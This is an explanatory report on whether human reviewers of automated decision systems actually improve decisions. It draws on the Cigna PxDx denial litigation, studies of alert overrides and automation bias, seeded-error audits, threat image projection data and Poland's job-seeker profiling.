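The report also explains why nobody hired the 250. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save 2.4 million dollars, or about 135 dollars per refusal. At that price, a real review would have cost more than it saved. Until then Cigna had paid for every such test without looking at the file, so it was choosing between paying without review and refusing without review. Refusing would shift the cost of errors from Cigna to patients, and Cigna estimated that only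 5 per cent of them would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment of routine claims, that doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that refusals did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna's plans promise that a medical director decides whether a treatment is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the promise cannot mean that an algorithm decides so long as a medical director "pushes the button". But on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true, so the court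 made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. It did find, on Cigna's evidence, that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds, but admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. It had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026), and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The timing figures therefore still rest on the journalists' documents and interviews.

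A second case at Cigna concerns a doctor who did open the files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Debby Day, a medical director there, kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong part of the body. In one file, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. By her account, her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Nurses rather than software prepared these files, but the same lesson applies to a deployer of an automated system. It needs to time reviews to know whether reviewers have enough time, but if it ranks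 reviewers by speed, careful reviewers will appear to perform worst.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Hurried reviewers tend to do whatever is quickest. At Cigna that was signing the PxDx batch, which accepted the recommendations, whereas for a prescribing doctor it is dismissing the alert, which overrides it.

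Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors overrode about half of the alerts. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate, so the high override rates don't show that doctors were careless. The appropriate share was 92 per cent for allergy alerts and 12 per cent for alerts about patients with weak kidneys. A doctor who has dismissed many pointless allergy warnings may well dismiss a kidney warning just as quickly. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* names frequent, unspecific alerts as a cause of both alert fatigue and low trust.

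The hospital would do better to switch off the kinds of alert that doctors nearly always override correctly, and keep the kinds they override wrongly, than to give doctors more time per alert. Most of the extra time would go to warnings that need only two seconds.

### Arizona's law on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, deals with the kind of review that the Cigna reporting described. Before an insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation request because the treatment isn't medically necessary, its medical director must "individually review the denial" using "independent medical judgment". The director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

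The last phrase covers a nurse or a contractor as well as software, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing that its tool isn't an algorithm. An earlier version, engrossed in the Arizona House, would have banned using artificial intelligence to deny such claims. The final Act doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and an insurer may still have software recommend refusals.

Signing fifty refusals at once clearly isn't individual review. It is less clear whether a doctor complies if she spends 40 seconds on each case and reads a summary written by the software. The Act sets no minimum time or workload limit, and it doesn't require a record of what the doctor read. Colorado's rules at least count having enough time as part of an employer's evidence. A cautious Arizona insurer should do the workload calculation for its own refusals and keep the result. Since the Act doesn't require a doctor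 to review approvals, the number of cases to review may be manageable.

### Experiments with less time

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) had people search X-rays of luggage for forbidden objects, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone and others had an automated aid. Having less time led to worse decisions among people working alone and those who received the aid's advice before looking at the image. It did not harm the decisions of people who received the advice after looking. In most conditions, though, the person and aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

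*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, tested whether more time reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. More time made people more willing to depart from an AI's wrong prediction. The researchers then gave people extra time on cases where the AI's confidence was low. When they explained the reason for the extra time, people did better on the low-confidence cases that the AI had got wrong.

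Participants in these experiments spent only seconds on each case and had no careers at stake, so a benefits office can't use the results to decide whether its reviewers need 8 minutes per case or 12. The results do support giving extra time to doubtful cases instead of dividing it evenly, as long as the office has checked that low confidence goes with more errors.

### What knowledge of the subject does and doesn't do

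A reviewer needs to know the subject and how this particular system fails, and she needs practice in disagreeing with the system. Employers usually check only her knowledge of the subject, by looking at her degree or years of service.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the images correctly and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong.

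When the suggestions were right, the beginners and the experts did equally well. A hospital with a reliable system therefore could not tell from its staff's ordinary results who could work without the system.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* likewise concluded that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It suggested onboarding tools that teach physicians a system's limitations before they first use it.

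### Onboarding from examples of failure

Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag (2022) developed one such method in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Trainees work through selected cases with the system's help, find out after each one whether the system was right, and write down their own rules for when to rely on it. In an experiment with questions about short texts, people who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards, but some people drew the wrong ones.

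Mozannar's group then added the rules to the lesson, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). A deployer could follow much the same procedure:

1. Collect past cases with the recommendation and the right answer for each.
2. Find groups of similar cases in which a reviewer's usual habit would mislead her, either because she trusts the system where it fails or because she doubts it where it is right.
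3. Describe each group in a sentence, and check the sentence against similar cases outside the group. (The researchers had a language model write and revise these descriptions.)
4. Have the trainee decide a case from the group, then show her the answer, the rule and a few more examples.
5. Test her on new cases, and compare her results with those of colleagues who have not yet had the training.

The training made people about 5 per cent more accurate at spotting traffic lights in degraded road pictures with an AI's help, but it brought no gain on the exam questions with GPT-3.5. A benefits office can't know in advance which of the two tasks its work resembles, so it shouldn't skip the fifth step.

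The descriptions can come from the office's list of failure conditions, but the second step also needs cases in which the system is right and people tend to doubt it. A course made only of failures may teach trainees to distrust every recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions some in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range. It helps to tell trainees what share of the real recommendations are wrong, and to end the course with a batch that has about the same error rate.

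### The heart-sound trial

The most direct test of whether doctors notice a failing system is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All learned beforehand that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in validation.

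The researchers had in fact set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which was a further sign that something had broken.

Participants classified 81 per cent of the first ten recordings correctly, so they would have done better to accept every AI suggestion. They classified 58 per cent of the last ten correctly. Half of the recordings were normal, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Their trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0. When the researchers asked afterwards what they had noticed, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen said the system had changed when asked directly.

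Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. This didn't improve their accuracy. On the last ten recordings they scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that judging first lowers accuracy.

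This group's first judgments stayed about as accurate throughout, but once the AI had become unreliable, their final answers were worse. They had often heard the heartbeat correctly and then deferred to the AI. A course on heart murmurs would not have fixed that, so training should include separate practice in disagreeing with the AI.

The setting was artificial. The participants had no patient to examine and no other records. The AI also got worse within a single session until it was wrong every time, and few real systems fail that completely. A real malfunction might be subtler and so harder to notice, but a doctor who can examine the patient might also have more evidence to check the AI against.

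### Why judging first has helped elsewhere

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had found the opposite in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace to make a meal lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some got it only if they asked. As a group, people using these three designs were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion with an explanation, which is the usual practice, though they liked the most effective designs least.

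The two studies differ in several ways. The meal experiment pooled judging first with two other techniques. It measured how often people followed wrong advice, while the heart-sound trial mainly measured accuracy on all recordings. Someone choosing an ingredient can also reason about it, perhaps recalling that rice is mostly starch, whereas a doctor who is unsure whether she heard a murmur can only replay the recording. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't say which of them matters.

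The 96 per cent figure probably played a part too. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of recordings, she believes the AI is right about 96 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. She should then expect to disagree with the AI on about 22 recordings in 100, and expect it to be right on 19 of those, so it makes sense for her to defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has actually dropped to 50 per cent, they will disagree on 50 recordings and she will be right on 40 of them, but nobody has told her about the drop. Forming her own opinion first does little good if she has an outdated reason to think the system's opinion is better.

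In that case, the rise in disagreement from 22 to 50 in 100 is a sign of a malfunction. A single doctor may put it down to a bad day, but software that stores first judgments can show the hospital the pattern across all doctors. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such changes. Judging first may therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the individual decision. It adds little burden if the office already allows 12 minutes per case, but a great deal if it allows only 3.6.

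### Physicians with training in AI

General training about AI is easier to buy than training on one system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether physicians with general training can still be misled. According to AI-Rx, a newsletter on health technology, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep an independent judgment. Each then worked on six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free suggestions and gave the other half suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

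Physicians given sound suggestions scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored about 73 per cent. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the gap between the two averages.

The trial is too limited to support the newsletter's conclusion that the solution is better system design rather than better education. All 44 physicians had the training, so the trial doesn't show how an untrained group would have done, and it might have done worse. The result does show that a certificate in AI literacy doesn't prove a reviewer will catch errors. The training was also general and did not teach the physicians which kinds of case this model got wrong.

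### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who could judge cases alone when the system arrived may not be able to two years later. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without software at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

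The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the fall. But the researchers compared two periods, and the patients in the second may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including those done with the software, so some of the drop may come from haste or fatigue. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the software they had got used to. The researchers didn't follow them long enough to see whether they recovered.

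Lost skill and lost attention lead to much the same precaution for a deployer. Either way, the doctors did worse without the software, and a reviewer faced with a wrong recommendation also has to manage without the system's help. In Allegheny County, the call workers who caught wrong scores had learned the job before there were any scores. Their successors will need another way to get that experience, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge before they see the recommendation may help preserve it.

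### The minimum evidence for a yes

| Evidence | What suffices | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Measured review time | Timings of competent people who decided at least 50 recent cases without the recommendation, repeated when the forms or the kind of case change | A manager's estimate, or the average from the current log |
| Workload limit | A written limit in hours, and records showing that busy days stayed within it | A limit that reviewers exceed every month-end |
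| Passed test on failure cases | Each reviewer catches a share of wrong recommendations fixed beforehand, and rejects few sound ones | A certificate of attendance |
| Regular unaided practice | A steady share of cases that she decides before seeing the recommendation, with her accuracy on record | Long service from before the system arrived |

The test needs enough wrong recommendations to separate good reviewers from lucky ones. With 20 wrong recommendations and a pass mark of 14, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run will pass about nine times in ten, and one who catches half will pass about one time in seventeen. With only five and a pass mark of four, the weaker reviewer will pass nearly one time in five, and the stronger one will fail about one time in four. The test also needs at least as many sound recommendations, mixed in at random, or someone who rejects everything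 will get full marks. After a reviewer passes, errors planted in her daily queue can show whether she stays as good.

No study has established how much unaided practice is enough. One case in ten seems a reasonable start, which gives a reviewer with 30 cases a day about 180 unaided cases in three months. If someone determines the correct answers to those cases, the office will know her unaided accuracy to within about six percentage points. That is enough to notice a steep fall, but a drop of six points, like the one in the colonoscopy study, could still be chance.

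Training and tests take time away from reviewing. If each of the four reviewers spends three hours a month on them, the office loses 2.5 per cent of its capacity and should plan for 117 cases a day instead of 120.

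## Do the reviewer's overrides improve decisions?

Reviewers can have authority, time and training and still make a system's decisions worse. Suppose the benefits office's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The reviewers override 60, but when the office checks the cases, it finds that only 20 of the overrides were correct. A manager who saw only the 6 per cent override rate might conclude that the reviewers think for themselves.

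| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 20 (correct overrides) | 40 (mistaken overrides) |
| Reviewer accepts | 30 (missed errors) | 910 (right decisions left alone) |

The software alone would have got 950 cases right. With the reviewers it gets 930, so accuracy has fallen from 95 to 93 per cent. The office can take three measures from the table:

- the share of errors caught, 20 of 50, or 40 per cent;
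- the share of right recommendations overturned, 40 of 950, or about 4 per cent;
- the share of overrides that were correct, 20 of 60, or 33 per cent.

Any one of these measures can mislead by itself. A reviewer can catch every wrong recommendation by rejecting them all, or avoid overturning any right ones by accepting them all. Even overturning only 4 per cent of right recommendations produces more mistaken overrides than correct ones, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

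The review may still be worth having if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. The 20 correct overrides prevent 20 accepted errors, but the 40 mistaken ones add 40 new errors, so the review reduces total harm only if an accepted error does more than twice as much harm as a mistaken override. This is the same as requiring the override threshold to be below 33 per cent, the share of overrides that were correct. The office should also count the reviewers' time, which is 200 hours for 1,000 cases at 12 minutes each.

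These are averages, and some kinds of override may be correct much more often than others. Suppose 15 of the 60 overrides corrected a wrong input, and 14 of those were correct. The other 45 rested on general doubts, and only 6 were correct. If the office allowed only the first kind, it would get 963 cases right, which is more than the software alone. The office can learn which kind works better only if reviewers record their reason for each override.

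### What an override rate can show

The override rate becomes somewhat informative once the office knows how often the system is wrong. If the system made 50 errors and the reviewers overrode it only 10 times, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. If they overrode it 60 times, at least 10 of the overrides were mistaken. The rate can set limits like these, but it can't show which cases the reviewers picked.

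An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If the tool were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, perfect reviewers would follow it 95 per cent of the time, but so could careless reviewers who overrode correct recommendations and missed the errors.

Regulators sometimes treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a fault. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance warning that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If a deployer responds by setting a minimum override rate and the system is good, most of the extra overrides will be mistaken.

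Improving the system can also turn a useful review into a harmful one. Suppose an update cuts the software's errors from 50 to 10 in 1,000, and the reviewers still catch 40 per cent of errors and overturn 4.2 per cent of right recommendations. They now correct 4 decisions and spoil about 42, so their review lowers accuracy from 99 to about 95 per cent. The override rate drops only slightly, from 6 to just under 5 per cent, so the office has to fill in the table again after every major update.

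### How to fill in the table

Accepting a recommendation leaves it unchanged, so only overrides can make decisions better or worse than the software alone. If the office can check only a few cases, it should start with the overrides. But it also needs to check acceptances, because a team whose only override corrected one of the software's 50 errors would have a perfect record on overrides.

The most direct way to test whether overrides improve decisions is an independent second review. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from parallel review, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided. Parallel review is better for measurement. The second reviewer should not see the software's recommendation either, because it may lead her to the same mistake as the first.

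Suppose the office rechecks all 60 overrides and a random sample of 188 of the 940 acceptances. It finds 6 missed errors in the sample and estimates that there are 30 among all the acceptances. Allowing for chance, the true number could be between about 14 and 64, so the reviewers may have caught between 24 and 59 per cent of all errors. The office now knows that the overrides did more harm than good on a simple count, but it has only a rough idea of how many errors the reviewers missed.

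The second reviewer will also make mistakes. If she is wrong about 5 per cent of the 182 correct acceptances in the sample, she will report about 9 false errors, more than the 6 real ones. A third person should therefore check every disputed case against the original documents before anyone counts it as an error.

The sample should cover different outcomes. The EDPS mentions 10 per cent of decision logs as a possible rate, and suggests checking a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The office then has to weight the results. If it checks half of the low-confidence cases and a tenth of the others, it has to count each error in the first group as two and each error in the second as ten.

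Checking overrides against later outcomes takes less work than a second review, but the selective labels problem affects overrides too. A bank learns whether an override was right only when the override turned a recommended refusal into a loan. A loan officer who wanted a clean record could override only recommendations to lend, since the bank would never find out whether the people she turned away would have repaid.

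Successful appeals, like complaints, reveal some errors but not the error rate. An appeal may also succeed because a document arrived after the decision, in which case the reviewer may have done nothing wrong.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

Unlike these methods, seeded errors give quick results even when real errors are rare, because the deployer knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the case. The EDPS accepts such tests where they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. The benefits office could run such a test as follows.

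1. Fix the pass mark and the number of seeded errors before the test starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
2. Take real errors from closed cases in which the right answer is certain. Change the names, dates and other identifying details, and have someone outside the team check that each file still makes sense. Invented errors tend to be too easy.
3. Mark the cases in a list that the reviewers can't see, and block them from every system that sends letters, changes payments or keeps official statistics. Follow one trial case through to the end to make sure that the block works.
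4. Tell the reviewers that tests take place, but not when. Insert the cases at random moments, at a rate of two or three in every hundred, and count them towards the workload limit.
5. Tell each reviewer straight after her decision that the case was a test and what the right answer was.
6. Count an error as caught only if she overrode the recommendation and named the fact that made it wrong. An override for an unrelated reason was luck.
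7. Report the results by type of error, and retire cases that reviewers have seen.

The third step protects claimants, since no real person's money depends on a test case. Altering the recommendation in a live case would be more realistic than using a closed one, but if the block failed, someone could lose their benefit. In a hospital, a false entry in a live patient's record could lead a nurse to give the wrong drug before anyone reveals the test.

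The office reviews 120 cases a day, so adding three test cases a day would take about 36 minutes of its reviewers' combined 24 hours and supply 30 seeded errors in ten working days. If the reviewers caught 18 of the 30, their success rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75 per cent. The office couldn't be confident that they had failed if the pass mark were 70 per cent, or that they had passed if it were 50. With 90 seeded errors and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 50 to 70 per cent. Each of the four reviewers would get only seven or eight of the 30 errors, far too few to compare one reviewer with another.

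Seeded errors fill in only the first column of the table, which shows how many errors reviewers catch. The office still needs to check real overrides to find out how many right recommendations reviewers overturn. It can also use real overrides to test whether the seeded errors are realistic. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of seeded errors and the same share of real ones, 20 correct overrides imply about 33 real errors. If the estimate from the second review is 50, the seeded errors were probably easier to catch than the real ones.

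### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with this kind of test. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the planted picture, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through.

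Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. To find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones, the researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of how well an officer performs. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, which took 214 tests on average. At three test cases a day, the benefits office would need more than six months to give each of its four reviewers 100 tests.

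The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on planted images also did better in these tests, but officers detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. A deployer can therefore use seeded errors to compare reviewers or track their performance over time, but a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of seeded errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

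Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved, came to recognise the images, or both. As more officers approached full marks, the test became worse at distinguishing between them. By the last six months, it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent. They had no usable data on false alarms, so they couldn't fill in the right-hand column of the table.

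The machines in that study had no automatic explosive detection, so the officers were searching for threats, not reviewing a recommendation. An evaluation that Maguire and Dunn prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration is a closer precedent because it covered planted images on the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically.

A test is also of little use if nobody collects the results. *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that TSA, the airport security agency, gather complete data and analyse them nationally. According to HSToday, a security news site, airports' reports had been incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO has since marked the recommendation to submit complete results as implemented.

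### What experiments show on average

Few deployers have run such tests, but researchers have often compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

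People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). A supplier can truthfully advertise the first result, but it doesn't show that overrides help. To find out whether they do, the deployer has to compare the reviewed decisions with the recommendations alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors cite one group of researchers who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent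 and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, and most of those experiments did not involve generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Much as before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The gap looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

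For the new analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based tools, so the older analysis is still the closer match for software like the benefits office's. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the authors warn that this doesn't prove dividing the work caused the improvement.

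Neither average shows what will happen in a particular office. A caseworker who can open a payslip that the software never received is better placed to correct it than someone who labels the same picture as the AI. But if the system is more accurate than its reviewers and they have no information it lacks, the deployer should expect their overrides to make decisions worse until a test shows otherwise.

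### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms, so government rules requiring them to do so make matters worse. Such rules reassure the public that a flawed system is safe to use. They also move blame from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who operate it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and the court's reassurance fails if the score can change one.

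Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Even if officers caught 80 per cent of the false matches, they would be left with about 19 wrong matches and at most 4 right ones out of every 100, so more careful review could not realistically make up for the system's errors.

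Green proposes that agencies produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, since better review can't fix a system that violates people's rights even when it is accurate. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these, people should decide by default, and they may use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

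He proposes running those experiments first with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the results, and an elected body or the public would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

A benefits office could produce much of this evidence while its software is running but staff don't yet see its recommendations. It could give staff 300 closed cases, including 30 in which the software was wrong, and show the recommendations to a random half of the staff. The office could then compare the accuracy of staff alone, the software alone and staff using the software. Regulators may eventually ask for something similar. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) says tests under the EU's AI Act are likely to range from simple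 checklists to experiments on whether oversight works.

### Other reasons to have a reviewer

The main reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list correcting errors as only one of several roles a person may have. Others include taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and being accountable. In the abstract, they recommend that policymakers regulate the person and machine as one system instead of carelessly adding a person.

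Reviewers who do harm when they check every recommendation can do a lot of good on appeal if contested recommendations are wrong more often. Suppose 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong, but 40 per cent of contested ones are. If the reviewers from the first table handled 1,000 contested cases, catching the same share of wrong recommendations and overturning the same share of correct ones as before, they would correct 160 decisions and spoil about 25. Green's objection that appeals come late and put the burden on the person harmed still stands, so an office that relies on them has to make them quick and easy to use.

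A deployer should still test whether its review serves these other purposes. If a reviewer is there to give reasons, an auditor can check whether her reasons match the file. If she is there to take over in a breakdown, the office can switch the software off for a day and see whether the work continues. If she is there to be accountable, she needs the power to change the decisions she answers for, because without it she can only take the blame. A deployer should write down which purposes its review serves, and it shouldn't claim that the review prevents errors if it has shown only that the review gives people a hearing.

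### What to do when the test fails

After a failed test, the office's first duty is to the people whose cases resemble the errors reviewers missed. It should reopen recent real cases of those kinds and have staff fully assess new ones before any adverse decision takes effect. The EDPS recommends analysing the root causes of failures instead of looking for someone to blame.

| Response | When it fits | What the office needs |
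|---|---|---|
| Repair the review | The test points to a cause that the office can fix | A second test with new seeded errors, on a fixed date |
| Narrow the system's use | The failures cluster in cases that staff or software can recognise | A rule that withholds the recommendation in those cases |
| Automate openly | The system alone does less harm than the system with reviewers, the decision needs little discretion, and the law allows it | Notice to the people affected, an appeal to someone with power to change the result, regular random checks, and a named person who can stop the system |
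| Withdraw the system | Staff do better without it, its errors are too costly, or the use is unacceptable however accurate it is | Enough trained staff to decide without it |

The four-cell table helps the office find out why reviewers make mistakes. Many missed errors suggest that reviewers lack time, don't know when the system is likely to fail or are afraid to disagree with it. Many mistaken overrides suggest that reviewers are replacing the system's forecasts with their own. In that case, the office can require a documented fact for each override. If it isn't sure which fix will work, it can try one with half the reviewers and compare the two groups on the same kinds of seeded error.

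The quickest remedy is often to use automated recommendations for fewer kinds of claims. If reviewers catch most errors involving duplicate employers but few involving back pay, the office can stop showing recommendations on claims with back pay and have staff decide those claims from the file.

If reviewers make the decisions worse, keeping them hides the fact that the software would do better alone and uses up hours that the office could spend on appeals and random checks. Automating openly avoids both problems, though many people will see it as the wrong response to a failed safeguard. The office then has to treat the decisions as solely automated, which the GDPR may forbid for decisions that seriously affect people. If it does, and the review can't be repaired, the office has to limit the software to decisions that the law lets it automate or withdraw it.

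## The questions applied to job-seeker profiling in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help each person could get. An adviser at the office made the final decision. Sociologists and auditors have examined the system, and in 2016 a court made the labour ministry disclose the scoring rules, so most of the checklist's questions can be answered.

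### How the software assigned a profile

The ministry developed the system for offices in almost 350 towns and cities. These offices belong to local government and don't report to the ministry. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that the questionnaire had 24 questions. The software answered eight from the office's records, including age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. The adviser asked the person the other sixteen as open questions, then picked the closest answers from fixed lists. The ministry recommended keeping the lists hidden so that people couldn't choose the answers that would get them more help.

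Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points for worse job prospects. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. It multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the results with fixed cut-offs.

The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. The description of the help comes from a note in which the government explained to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, why it wanted to repeal profiling.

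| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I, independent and active | 2 to 5 per cent | Job offers; where justified, careers advice, training, vouchers or money to start a business |
| II, in need of intensive support | About two-thirds | Everything the office offered, except one integration programme |
| III, furthest from work | Around 30 per cent | Special programmes, the integration programme, supported employment and outsourced services; where justified, careers advice |

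Offices rarely ran the programmes for profile III, so most people in it got no help. People who refused to be profiled fared worse. According to the Sejm note, a first refusal meant losing unemployed status for 120 days, and free health insurance depended on that status.

To change a profile, the adviser selected a different one and typed a justification. She saw a warning in green that she "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Accepting the profile required no justification.

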